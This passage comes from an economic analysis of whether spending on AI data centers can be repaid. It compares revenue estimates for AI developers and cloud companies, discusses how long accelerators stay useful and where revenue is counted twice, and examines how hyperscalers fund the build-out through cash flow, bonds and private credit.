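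The requirement that productivity nearly triple applies only to the AI sector, which makes up about 3 percent of the economy in the model. The summary line of Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), an article for a general audience, reads as though productivity in general may have to rise that much. The model's measure of productivity is also broader than output per hour, because it rises when the sector employs more people. If the sector's productivity rises 2.7-fold and no further, the American economy ends up about 5 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without the increase.

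That 5 percent is a rough estimate of the productivity gain in the Journal's warning, and it is far more than some economists expect. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

The model cannot be used to determine which is right. Wachter and Wachter use it to infer what managers believe, and they accept that managers may be wrong, as they were about fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s. They also consider whether each company is building for a market that only one of them can win. Even if every company expected to be the sole survivor, its own spending would require productivity to rise by a factor of 2.0 (Amazon) to 6.1 (Oracle).

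If the assets last longer, the productivity increase falls to a factor of 2.2. Required output barely changes because the companies start with more capital to earn a return on. Jessica Wachter's *AI transition calculator* offers a spreadsheet for trying other inputs.

### Whose revenue counts

| Calculation | Spending | Required each year | Main assumptions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
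| Worked example | $5.2 trillion in all, 2025 to 2030 | $2.2 trillion | 10% return, 5-year equipment, half of revenue left | Payments by AI's final customers |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | more than $5 trillion in all, to 2030 | $650 billion | 10% return forever | Revenue from AI |
| Bain, September 2025 | about $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion | Spending is 25% of revenue | New cloud revenue |
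| Bain, September 2026 | up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | $6 trillion | Spending is 25% of revenue | Revenue of the AI industry |
| Wachter and Wachter, June 2026 | $2.45 trillion in all, 2024 to 2027 | $2.0 trillion to $2.3 trillion | 15% return, 4-year equipment, a third of output to capital | Value added by the AI sector |

The last column matters because the same dollar can pass through several companies. *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (Mitchell, 2025) describes Bain's $2 trillion as new cloud revenue. If a business pays an AI developer $100 and the developer pays a cloud company $60 of it for computing, cloud revenue is $60, but the two companies' sales add up to $160. Only the customer's $100 is available to cover both companies' costs.

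Bain's 2025 calculation also counted money that was not yet revenue. According to OODA Loop, it assumed that American companies would move all their spending on in-house computing to the cloud and put their savings from AI into new data centers. Even with that money included, Bain reported an $800 billion shortfall. The real shortfall could be larger, because companies could instead keep the savings as profit or pass them on in lower prices.

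### How long accelerators stay useful

How long the equipment lasts is one of the largest uncertainties in estimating the required revenue, and the evidence on it conflicts. In the worked example, shortening the equipment's life from six years to three raises the required revenue from $2.0 trillion to $3.1 trillion, not counting the extra chips companies would have to buy.

Technology companies assume longer lives in their accounts. According to Wachter and Wachter, companies usually assumed before 2022 that servers would last three to four years. Microsoft then raised its assumption from four years to six, which it expected to add $3.7 billion to operating income in one year. Alphabet made the same change in 2023, reducing that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Meta went from four years to five and a half in three steps, and Amazon went from three to six.

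This is weak evidence about accelerators. The companies made most of these changes between 2020 and early 2024, when ordinary servers were a larger part of what they owned, and Microsoft attributed its change to software that made its servers more efficient. A longer life in the accounts also does not reduce the revenue needed to recover the cost of a chip unless the chip earns money for longer.

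Amazon has since partly reversed course. In February 2025 it cut the estimated useful life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing faster technological change, particularly in AI. The change added $217 million to its depreciation each quarter, and Amazon had already taken a $920 million charge for equipment it retired early. A company has little reason to exaggerate a cost that lowers its profit, so this change deserves more weight than the extensions. But it applied to only part of Amazon's equipment, and five years is still longer than McKinsey's four.

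Critics give much shorter estimates of the hardware's useful life. The economist Storm warns in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that specialized chips and servers could become economically obsolete within two or three years. He concludes that the planned $5 trillion of investment will not pay off. Wachter and Wachter also mention estimates of two to three years for heavily used accelerators.

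The argument for a short life is based more on competition from newer chips than on wear. Van Nieuwerburgh finds lending against AI hardware riskier than lending against aircraft because the hardware's value depends on how AI models develop and how much computing people want. Scarce power could shorten the hardware's life further. If a site cannot get more electricity, its owner may replace working chips with new ones that do more with the same power.

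The rental prices that Goldman Sachs studied are the best evidence that older accelerators keep earning revenue. They make a two-year useful life seem unlikely today, but they provide little evidence about 2030, when far more chips will be on the market.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a chip as either useful or worthless. A chip can run for six years while its rent falls every year. Suppose the income from a $100 chip drops by a quarter each year for five years. To return 10 percent, the chip must earn about $41 in the first year and $13 in the last, compared with $26 a year if income stayed level. An owner who counts on five equal years will fall short if income declines this way, even if the chip lasts as long as expected.

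A life of four to six years fits the current evidence better than two or three. The main risk for owners is that prices fall as the large purchases of 2026 and 2027 reach their third and fourth years.

### Annual sums, profit and chip sales

Dividing the $7 trillion figure by one year's AI revenue makes the gap look several times larger than it is. It is fairer to compare the yearly charge for the assets with one year's revenue, or the full $7 trillion with total revenue over the life of the assets.

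JPMorgan estimated that a 10 percent return would require $650 billion in annual revenue. It also expected the hyperscalers to spend $650 billion on capex in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In January it had expected $533 billion. The match between the two $650 billion figures is a coincidence and does not mean that $650 billion in revenue would be enough to break even.

Several reports on Bain's work treat a revenue shortfall as a lack of money to invest. Tom's Hardware called the $800 billion a cash shortfall, and Mitchell called it a shortfall in funding. At Bain's ratio, $800 billion of revenue supports only $200 billion of investment. Dina likewise calls the $6 trillion of revenue the data centers' "bill", though Bain expects them to cost at most $1.5 trillion that year.

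Required revenue is also much larger than required profit. In the worked example, owners collect $2.2 trillion and have $1.1 trillion left after running costs. Depreciation in equal yearly amounts takes about $0.75 trillion of that, leaving a profit before interest and tax of about $0.34 trillion, less than a sixth of revenue.

Chip sales cannot repay the spending because they are part of it. When Nvidia sells an accelerator to a cloud company, Nvidia records revenue and the cloud company records capex. That purchase is repaid only when someone outside the AI supply chain pays to use AI.

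It is becoming harder to tell from company accounts how much revenue comes from customers' own investment in AI hardware. Wachter and Wachter quote Alphabet's disclosure that its cloud division will supply several gigawatts of TPU hardware for customers' own sites and record most of the revenue in 2027. Those sales will increase Google's cloud revenue, but the customers will still have to earn back what they spend on the hardware.

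## Measuring the revenue that AI brings in

In the autumn of 2026, people and businesses were paying for AI at a rate of roughly $110 billion to $200 billion a year. That is 5 to 9 percent of the $2.2 trillion a year that would repay McKinsey's projected AI spending in the worked example. To close the gap by late 2030, revenue would have to grow by 82 to 111 percent a year. The two largest independent AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, recently grew faster than that, but OpenAI's sales seem to have stalled in October and November.

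### What the developers take in

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most reliable numbers because it had to publish its accounts in a prospectus before it could sell shares to the American public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes the latest figures from the prospectus's 2 November version. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.38 billion a year earlier. Adding $16.3 billion from the first half brings the nine-month total to $33.2 billion. Revenue for the year will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third, and $58 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's rate.

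Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was far smaller. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $1.16 billion for the first half. The total reached $2.5 billion by the end of the third quarter, and the fourth quarter probably added about $2 billion. A Chinese summary of CNBC's *Anthropic tells investors annualized revenue run rate climbed to $65 billion* (2026) puts the whole of 2025 at about $10 billion. That figure is probably a run rate mistaken for a full-year total, because it would require sales of $7.5 billion in the fourth quarter followed by only $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

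A run rate is a recent period's sales, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The January figure is correct as a run rate, but it is about twice what customers paid the company in 2025.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144 percent the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

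OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, so its revenue figures come from leaks and comparisons. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent from the second quarter to the third, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion.

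Then OpenAI's revenue growth seems to have stopped. In early December The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below internal expectations. The Journal attributed this partly to customers' cool reception of the newest model, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. In October, OpenAI had still expected to end the year at $70 billion or more, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Advertising is still small, at a run rate of $3 billion.

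OpenAI's run rate is also less reliable than Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Landymore describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of what customers will spend on usage. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number. If the run rate is right, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $35 billion in all of 2026, assuming first-quarter revenue of $5 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together would then take in $85 billion to $93 billion in 2026.

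### What the cloud companies take in

The cloud companies' revenue is larger but is a weaker measure of what AI brings in. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at AWS grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter to a run rate of $184 billion. Microsoft gave quarterly revenue for Azure, its cloud computing service, for the first time, and Bishop reports that it was $33.2 billion, up 48 percent. Neither company separates AI from the storage, databases and ordinary computing that it also rents out. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, the press release for the same quarter, gives a broader figure of $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", which includes office software subscriptions.

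Microsoft discloses what it earns from OpenAI. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German summary of the results, gives $10 billion for the quarter, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and $24.1 billion for the fiscal year that ended in June.

| Company | Amount | Kind of number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $4.5 billion | Full year 2025, partly estimated | All revenue |
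| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | All revenue |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026, implied | All revenue |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | Run rate, end of November 2026 | All revenue |
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | All of AWS |
| Microsoft | $33.2 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | All of Azure |
| Microsoft | $24.1 billion | Fiscal year to June 2026 | Sales to OpenAI and revenue share |

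These rows cannot simply be added up. They mix quarterly figures with annual ones and AI with other business, and some of the same dollars appear in more than one row.

### Following one subscription

Double counting grows when chip purchases are included, and the timing of payments starts to matter. Suppose a subscriber pays an AI developer $240 a year, and the developer spends $120 of that renting computing from a cloud company. To serve this subscriber, the cloud company has bought $200 worth of chips, which will last five years.

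| | First year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber pays the developer | $240 | $1,200 |
| Developer pays the cloud company | $120 | $600 |
| Cloud company pays the chip maker | $200 | $200 |
| Sum of the three companies' sales | $560 | $2,000 |
| Money from outside the chain | $240 | $1,200 |

The cloud company is $80 short in the first year, before paying for electricity. It gets its money back only if that subscriber or another one keeps paying.

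In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's customers paid it about $10 billion, and Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI. Adding these figures counts money twice, giving $20 billion of "AI revenue" when customers paid only about half that. Including chip sales makes the total even larger. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) lists the latest quarterly results as of August: $75.2 billion for Nvidia's data-center business, $10.8 billion for Broadcom's AI chips and $5.8 billion for AMD's data-center business. These total almost $92 billion, more than three times what OpenAI and Anthropic took in during the third quarter.

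Counting a payment only when the buyer uses the AI and does not resell it avoids double counting, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. OpenAI supplies models to Cursor, a programming tool, and OpenAI's revenue includes only part of what customers pay Cursor. Amazon's Bedrock service gives businesses access to models from several developers, and some of what a customer pays Amazon can be counted again as a developer's revenue.

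### A range for what users pay

The range of $110 billion to $200 billion combines the two developers' revenue with an allowance for AI that other customers buy directly from Amazon and Microsoft.

| Part | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $68 billion | Third quarter times four |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $50 billion | Third quarter times four, or November run rate |
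| AI bought from AWS and Azure by others | $0 | $80 billion | Growth in cloud sales over a year |
| Total | $108 billion | $198 billion | |

The last part is the weakest. AWS and Azure together took in about $24 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. OpenAI accounts for at least $4 billion of the increase if its payments to Microsoft rose steadily, since they averaged only $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. The remaining $20 billion or so is about $80 billion a year. Attributing all of it to AI is generous, because ordinary cloud computing was growing too and some of the increase must be rent from Anthropic. But the figure leaves out AI services that customers were already buying a year earlier. Zero is plainly too low, so the true figure is probably well inside the range.

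The estimate leaves out Google's AI subscriptions, Microsoft's AI assistants, Chinese developers, and the AI services that Alphabet and Oracle sell to ordinary businesses. The generous cloud allowance offsets some of these omissions. The computing that Alphabet and Oracle rent to OpenAI and Anthropic should stay out, because the developers' customers already pay for it and including it would count the same money twice.

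The estimate also leaves out the revenue companies gain by using AI in their own businesses. Alphabet and Meta, for example, use it to choose which advertisements to show. If better selection raises the sales of a $200 billion advertising business by 5 percent, the owner gains $10 billion, but its accounts record the gain as advertising revenue. McKinsey's $5.2 trillion includes the accelerators that do this work, so leaving out the added advertising revenue makes AI's shortfall look somewhat larger than it is.

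When a hyperscaler uses its own AI to write software with fewer programmers, the savings help pay for its data centers. If a bank does the same with rented AI, the data center's owner receives only what the bank pays for the service. The rest of the bank's gain counts toward the economy's productivity, which was the Journal's concern, but doesn't help pay for the data centers.

### Backlog

Cloud companies answer doubts about revenue by pointing to their backlog, meaning sales that are under contract but not yet delivered. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73 percent in a year. AWS had $578 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At its third-quarter pace, AWS would take a little over three years to deliver it all.

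A large part of these contracts depends on two customers. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of additional Azure services, equal to 37 percent of Microsoft's backlog. OpenAI's actual share may differ because it has used some of that commitment and may have signed other contracts. OpenAI also has a $300 billion deal with Oracle, according to *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026).

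The known concentration is lower at Amazon. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to AWS, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), which was written before the prospectus became public. That is at least 17 percent of AWS's backlog if most of the spending is still to come. OpenAI has also expanded its dealings with AWS, so the two developers' combined share is probably higher. Alphabet also depends on Anthropic, which has promised Google's cloud about $121 billion.

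Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The payments are spread over about two decades and average about $45 billion a year, two-thirds of Anthropic's current annual revenue. OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft and Oracle alone totaled $550 billion when it made them, or 11 years of revenue at its current run rate. Neither company can meet these commitments from its present sales, so they can pay only if they grow or investors keep supplying money.

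Strict contracts don't solve this problem. Tully examined seven of Anthropic's infrastructure deals, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. Those terms stop Anthropic from backing out if it changes its mind, but they would protect suppliers less if it ran out of money. If a customer owes $300 billion over the life of a contract and can pay only $150 billion, the contract is worth $150 billion plus whatever other customers will pay for the unused capacity.

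Other customers would probably take that capacity quickly now. But a developer is most likely to run out of money when demand for AI is weak, and rents for accelerators would also be falling then. So the backlog is least dependable in the conditions the Journal was worried about.

Payments show little sign of trouble so far. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. At the third quarter's pace, that is about 65 days of sales, which is not unusual between large companies.

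### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money that AI developers pay to cloud companies came from those same companies. The $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026 included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic is also one of the largest customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power.

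If a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on that company's computing, the cloud company gets its cash back and has a stake in the developer and $5 billion of new revenue. It still has to pay to run the machines, and nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. If investors then see the revenue as proof of demand and bid up the developer's shares, the cloud company's stake rises in value. Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a further upward adjustment of about $50.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026. These gains are separate from the cloud division's operating profit and are not payments by customers.

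Companies can have ordinary reasons for such deals. A supplier may know a customer's prospects better than a bank does, and a developer short of cash may be glad to pay partly in shares. But the supplier risks losing on both the shares and the sales if the customer fails.

For Anthropic, the circular part seems small. Hyperscalers supplied less than a quarter of the May round, and Amazon's $5 billion is at most a twentieth of what Anthropic has promised to spend at AWS. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Customers were therefore covering most of what Anthropic paid its suppliers, at least until the third quarter. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker but suggests the opposite, since OpenAI was spending much more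 than it earned.

### Slok's argument and the companies' reply

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made the critics' case on 7 August 2026, within a week of the Journal's warning. According to Rogelberg, Slok sorted AI companies into four groups: chips and equipment, energy, cloud computing, and models and applications. The chip and equipment makers kept 41 percent of their revenue as profit. Model and application companies had an operating margin of minus 59 percent, which means they spent $159 for every $100 they took in. Slok concluded that the boom's profits are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers". He argues that the chip makers' profits are real but depend on unprofitable customers that must keep growing or raising money.

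The two developers' combined third-quarter results support Slok's average margin. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion. Anthropic lost $0.6 billion on $17 billion. Together they lost about $14 billion on $27 billion, a margin of minus 52 percent, and nearly all of the loss was OpenAI's. Anthropic's own margin was only about minus 4 percent. It had made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter, and its third-quarter loss included $2 billion of charges for an employee donation program.

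Slok's account of where the money comes from needs a larger correction. If the developers' investors covered the whole $14 billion loss, that would pay for only about 15 percent of the $92 billion in quarterly chip sales. Most of the money for chips must come from elsewhere, mainly from the hyperscalers' borrowing and their profits from older businesses. Slok is right that AI's customers do not yet pay for the build-out. But if investors stopped funding OpenAI, the chip makers would lose only a minority of their sales, unless the hyperscalers became alarmed and cut back too.

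The companies reply that they can sell everything they build. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" almost as fast. He expects AWS to grow about 40 percent in each of the next two years and to become a business of more than $1 trillion within five to ten years.

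Jassy has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's costs support his claim. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than computing booked years ahead. A company pays that premium only when capacity is scarce and it has a use for the computing. Ordinary businesses are also using more AI. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, and Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold.

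A shortage of capacity is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those competing for computing are AI developers spending their investors' money. They would fill data centers for a while even if their own customers lost interest. SiliconANGLE analyst Dave Vellante argues that shortages of memory, chip packaging and power also hide any overbuilding, because owners can rent out every machine at a high price until supply catches up. He thinks the bubble can still burst while AI keeps working well, if supply catches up before use and cash flow have grown enough.

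OpenAI's stalled revenue is the first serious evidence against the claim of unlimited demand. Customers may have reached the limit of what they want to pay for AI, or they may have moved to Anthropic and Google because they disliked OpenAI's new model. Forlini's report that Google's latest model is gaining market share supports the second explanation. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue grows strongly while OpenAI's stays flat, that would suggest customers have mostly changed suppliers.

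### The growth needed

If revenue is S today and must reach R in n years, the yearly growth rate is:

(R / S)^(1/n) − 1

The table applies this to the range for late 2026, with four years to late 2030 and five to late 2031.

| Target | Revenue a year | By | Growth a year from $200 billion | Growth a year from $110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's minimum | $650 billion | 2030 | 34% | 56% |
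| Worked example | $2.2 trillion | 2030 | 82% | 111% |
| Worked example | $2.2 trillion | 2031 | 62% | 82% |
| Bain's forecast for existing products, low | $1.2 trillion | 2031 | 43% | 61% |
| Bain's forecast for existing products, high | $1.8 trillion | 2031 | 55% | 75% |
| Bain's requirement | $6 trillion | 2031 | 97% | 123% |

Dina reports that paying for the build-out on Bain's terms, with $6 trillion in AI revenue, would mean adding about one percentage point to global GDP growth every year.

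Revenue has recently grown faster than any of these rates at the AI developers, but slower than most of them at the cloud companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. AWS grew 39 percent and Azure 48 percent, but those figures understate the growth of AI because they include ordinary cloud computing, which is growing more slowly.

Growth of 82 to 111 percent a year is equivalent to 16 to 21 percent a quarter, which is easier to check as results come out. OpenAI and Anthropic together grew by about 48 percent from the second quarter to the third, more than twice as fast as necessary. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November.

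Anthropic projects growth close to the required pace. SentiSense's *Anthropic Reports $11.5B Revenue in Second Quarter* cites internal projections of roughly $200 billion in revenue by 2028. To reach that from between $50 billion and $58 billion in 2026, revenue would have to grow by 85 to 100 percent a year. But Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing companies in the industry, and in the worked example the whole industry has to grow about that fast, for two years longer.

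The required growth is hardest to achieve in the later years. Growing by 111 percent a year from $110 billion means adding about $120 billion in revenue in the first year and almost $1.2 trillion in the fourth. Starting from $200 billion, revenue still has to rise by about $1 trillion in the fourth year. Price cuts make this harder, because use must then grow faster than revenue.

A nearer target is the revenue needed to support the data centers already built. By the earlier estimate, the world spent between $1.0 trillion and $1.3 trillion on data centers in the 18 months to mid-2026. If AI accounts for 78 percent of that, as in McKinsey's total, and each dollar spent requires 42 cents of revenue a year, the target is about $330 billion to $430 billion a year. Present revenue is between a quarter and three-fifths of that amount. Part of the shortfall exists only because some of the equipment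 was not yet running. At the growth rates in the table's first row for the worked example, revenue would reach the target in roughly one to two years, but by then the companies will have spent at least another trillion dollars.

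## Checking whether cash flow and borrowing can carry the spending

For now, the largest technology companies can pay for the build-out, but no longer from cash flow alone. In the four quarters to September 2026, Amazon's capex exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. Alphabet had a surplus over the same period but a shortfall in each of the last two quarters. Both can still borrow a great deal. Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and developers with a single tenant have much less room to borrow, and lenders grew wary of them in the autumn of 2026.

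Companies cannot pay suppliers in 2026 with revenue that AI may earn in 2030. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 16 October, cites a Gartner forecast that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion of related revenue in that time. On Gartner's numbers, at least $3.4 trillion has to come from companies' older businesses, lenders or shareholders, and more once running costs are included. This comparison is a fair test of cash but too harsh a test of whether the investment pays off, because equipment that companies buy in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030.

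### Free cash flow at Amazon and Alphabet

| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Amazon, four quarters to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | minus $42.4 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $165 billion | about $91 billion | about $73 billion |
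| Alphabet, four quarters to September 2026 | about $180 billion | $159.8 billion | $19.7 billion |

Amazon's capex in the table is the difference between the two cash flow figures the company reports. The Alphabet rows combine quarterly numbers and growth rates from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

Amazon's cash shortfall comes from higher capex rather than a weaker existing business. Its operating cash flow was 29 percent higher in the latest four quarters than in the four before them, but its capex was 82 percent higher. Amazon still had free cash flow of $1.2 billion in the four quarters to March 2026, so almost the whole shortfall appeared within six months.

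The hyperscalers' combined capex will probably exceed their operating cash flow in 2027. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports JPMorgan's June forecast that their operating cash flow would pass $900 billion that year and their capex $1.1 trillion, a gap of about $200 billion. Goldman Sachs has since put their 2027 capex at $1.2 trillion, according to *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (央广网, 2026), an article on China National Radio's website. That would widen the gap to about $300 billion if operating cash flow matches JPMorgan's forecast.

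Free cash flow makes companies that lease equipment look financially stronger than they are. Microsoft obtained $5.8 billion of equipment through finance leases in the third quarter of 2026. This did not reduce its free cash flow that quarter, but Microsoft will pay for the equipment over the coming years.

### Why Alphabet's profit rose while its cash fell

A company's profit can rise while its cash flow falls, as Alphabet's did in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating income, the profit from its businesses before interest, tax and investment gains, rose 30 percent to $40.6 billion. Its free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion a year earlier to minus $9.1 billion. The table starts from net income, the profit left after all costs and taxes.

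| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | $26.5 billion |
| Depreciation, added back | $8.4 billion |
| Employees' pay in shares, added back | $8.6 billion |
| Losses on securities, added back | $9.0 billion |
| Other adjustments, by subtraction | $7.2 billion |
| Cash tied up in stock, unpaid bills and similar items | minus $17.4 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $42.3 billion |
| Capex | minus $51.4 billion |
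| Free cash flow | minus $9.1 billion |

The added-back items reduced profit without using any cash that quarter. Depreciation is the most important of them for data centers. Alphabet's capex rose $27.4 billion from a year earlier, but its depreciation rose only $2.8 billion, so most of the extra spending has yet to reduce its profit. If Alphabet had deducted the quarter's capex in full instead of spreading the cost over several years, it would have reported an operating loss of $2.4 billion instead of operating income of $40.6 billion.

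About $6 billion of the fall in free cash flow came from lower operating cash flow rather than higher capex. Operating cash flow fell partly because Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the nine months to the end of September. Alphabet gives no reason for the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems of its own AI chips, which it would have to build first. If the inventory is for those systems, some of the cash should return when customers pay.

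Alphabet will have to record the delayed depreciation charges even if it stops expanding. The $160 billion it spent over the latest four quarters would add about $20 billion a year to depreciation once everything is running, assuming 65 percent went to servers that last six years and the rest to buildings that last 20. Total depreciation in the third quarter was equivalent to $33 billion a year, which already includes the first part of that increase.

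Amazon's net income is an even poorer guide to its cash. Over the latest four quarters, net income was about $135 billion, while free cash flow was negative. The income included a $16.8 billion gain on Amazon's Anthropic investments in the first quarter of 2026 and $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax in the second, mainly from the same investments. Such gains don't give Amazon cash to spend on construction unless it sells some of the stake.

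Alphabet covered its third-quarter shortfall several times over. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no shares. It will need some of that money in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow is between $42 billion, as in the third quarter, and $52 billion, as in the last quarter of 2025, it will fall $11 billion to $31 billion short of planned capex. Some of Alphabet's purchase commitments and leases run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

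### Where the outside money comes from

Bonds are the largest source of outside funding, and companies must pay interest on them every year and repay the full sum on a fixed date. The five hyperscalers sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Reuters figures in the Miami Herald. JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 rose from about $250 billion in June to $317 billion in August and $368 billion in late November, when it also forecast $450 billion for 2027. The three forecasts for 2026 may not cover exactly the same companies and markets, but the increase is too large for such differences to explain all of it.

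JPMorgan distinguishes this corporate debt from project-level debt. A corporation can repay its lenders from any of its businesses and spend the borrowed money where it likes. Project-level debt is repaid mainly from the cash that one project earns, usually under a long contract. A separate company typically owns the data center, borrows to build it and repays the lenders out of the rent. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expected about $85 billion of data-center project financing in 2026, and more than $100 billion if most of the planned projects went ahead.

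A data center's project-level debt can stay out of the accounts of the company that uses the data center. That company still owes rent, often for many years, so its reported debt understates its obligations. Meta's $279 billion of future data-center leases is the largest example so far.

Companies also borrow from private credit funds, which collect money from investors such as pension funds and lend it without a bank or a public bond sale. The terms are often confidential, which makes private credit the hardest of these sources to measure. Lending with the chips as collateral is still at an early stage, but JPMorgan thinks it could reach trillions of dollars by the end of the decade. Lenders would need repayment before newer chips drive down the value of the old ones, so these loans should be much shorter than loans on buildings.

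A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was the largest on record, at about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. That would cover less than two years of average payments on Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases.

### JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion of debt

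In June 2026, JPMorgan raised its estimate of AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion and said that debt would fund about $4.1 trillion of it. 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) breaks down the total.

| Source of money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade bonds, from borrowers with good credit ratings | $2.1 trillion | 38% |
| Alternative capital, such as private credit | $1.4 trillion | 25% |
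| Leveraged finance, meaning loans and bonds of riskier borrowers | $0.35 trillion | 6% |
| Structured products, which investors buy for a share of the payments on many loans or leases | $0.3 trillion | 5% |
| Companies' own cash flow | $1.0 trillion | 18% |
| New share capital | $0.4 trillion | 7% |

The first four rows add up to $4.15 trillion, so JPMorgan reaches its $4.1 trillion debt figure only by including all $1.4 trillion of alternative capital. Without that row, debt is half of the total. JPMorgan seems to have calculated the row by subtracting every other source from the total, so it is better read as a gap that JPMorgan expects private lenders to fill than as money they have offered.

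The share also covers many borrowers besides the hyperscalers. JPMorgan raised its debt estimate because lenders were financing a larger part of each project. According to Estrada, loans averaged more than 85 percent of a project's cost, and some exceeded 90 percent. Owners who borrow $8.5 billion for a $10 billion data center put in only $1.5 billion themselves. If the data center then loses more than 15 percent of its value, it is worth less than the loan.

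The largest companies are far from borrowing three-quarters of what they spend. Over the latest four quarters, Amazon and Alphabet's combined operating cash flow equaled 94 percent of their capex. JPMorgan expects $1 trillion to come from companies' own cash through 2030, which looks small beside its forecast of $900 billion in operating cash flow for the hyperscalers in 2027 alone. Part of that cash has other uses, such as dividends and warehouses. But JPMorgan's analysts described much of the borrowing as a choice, because companies would rather borrow while terms are good and keep their cash for later.

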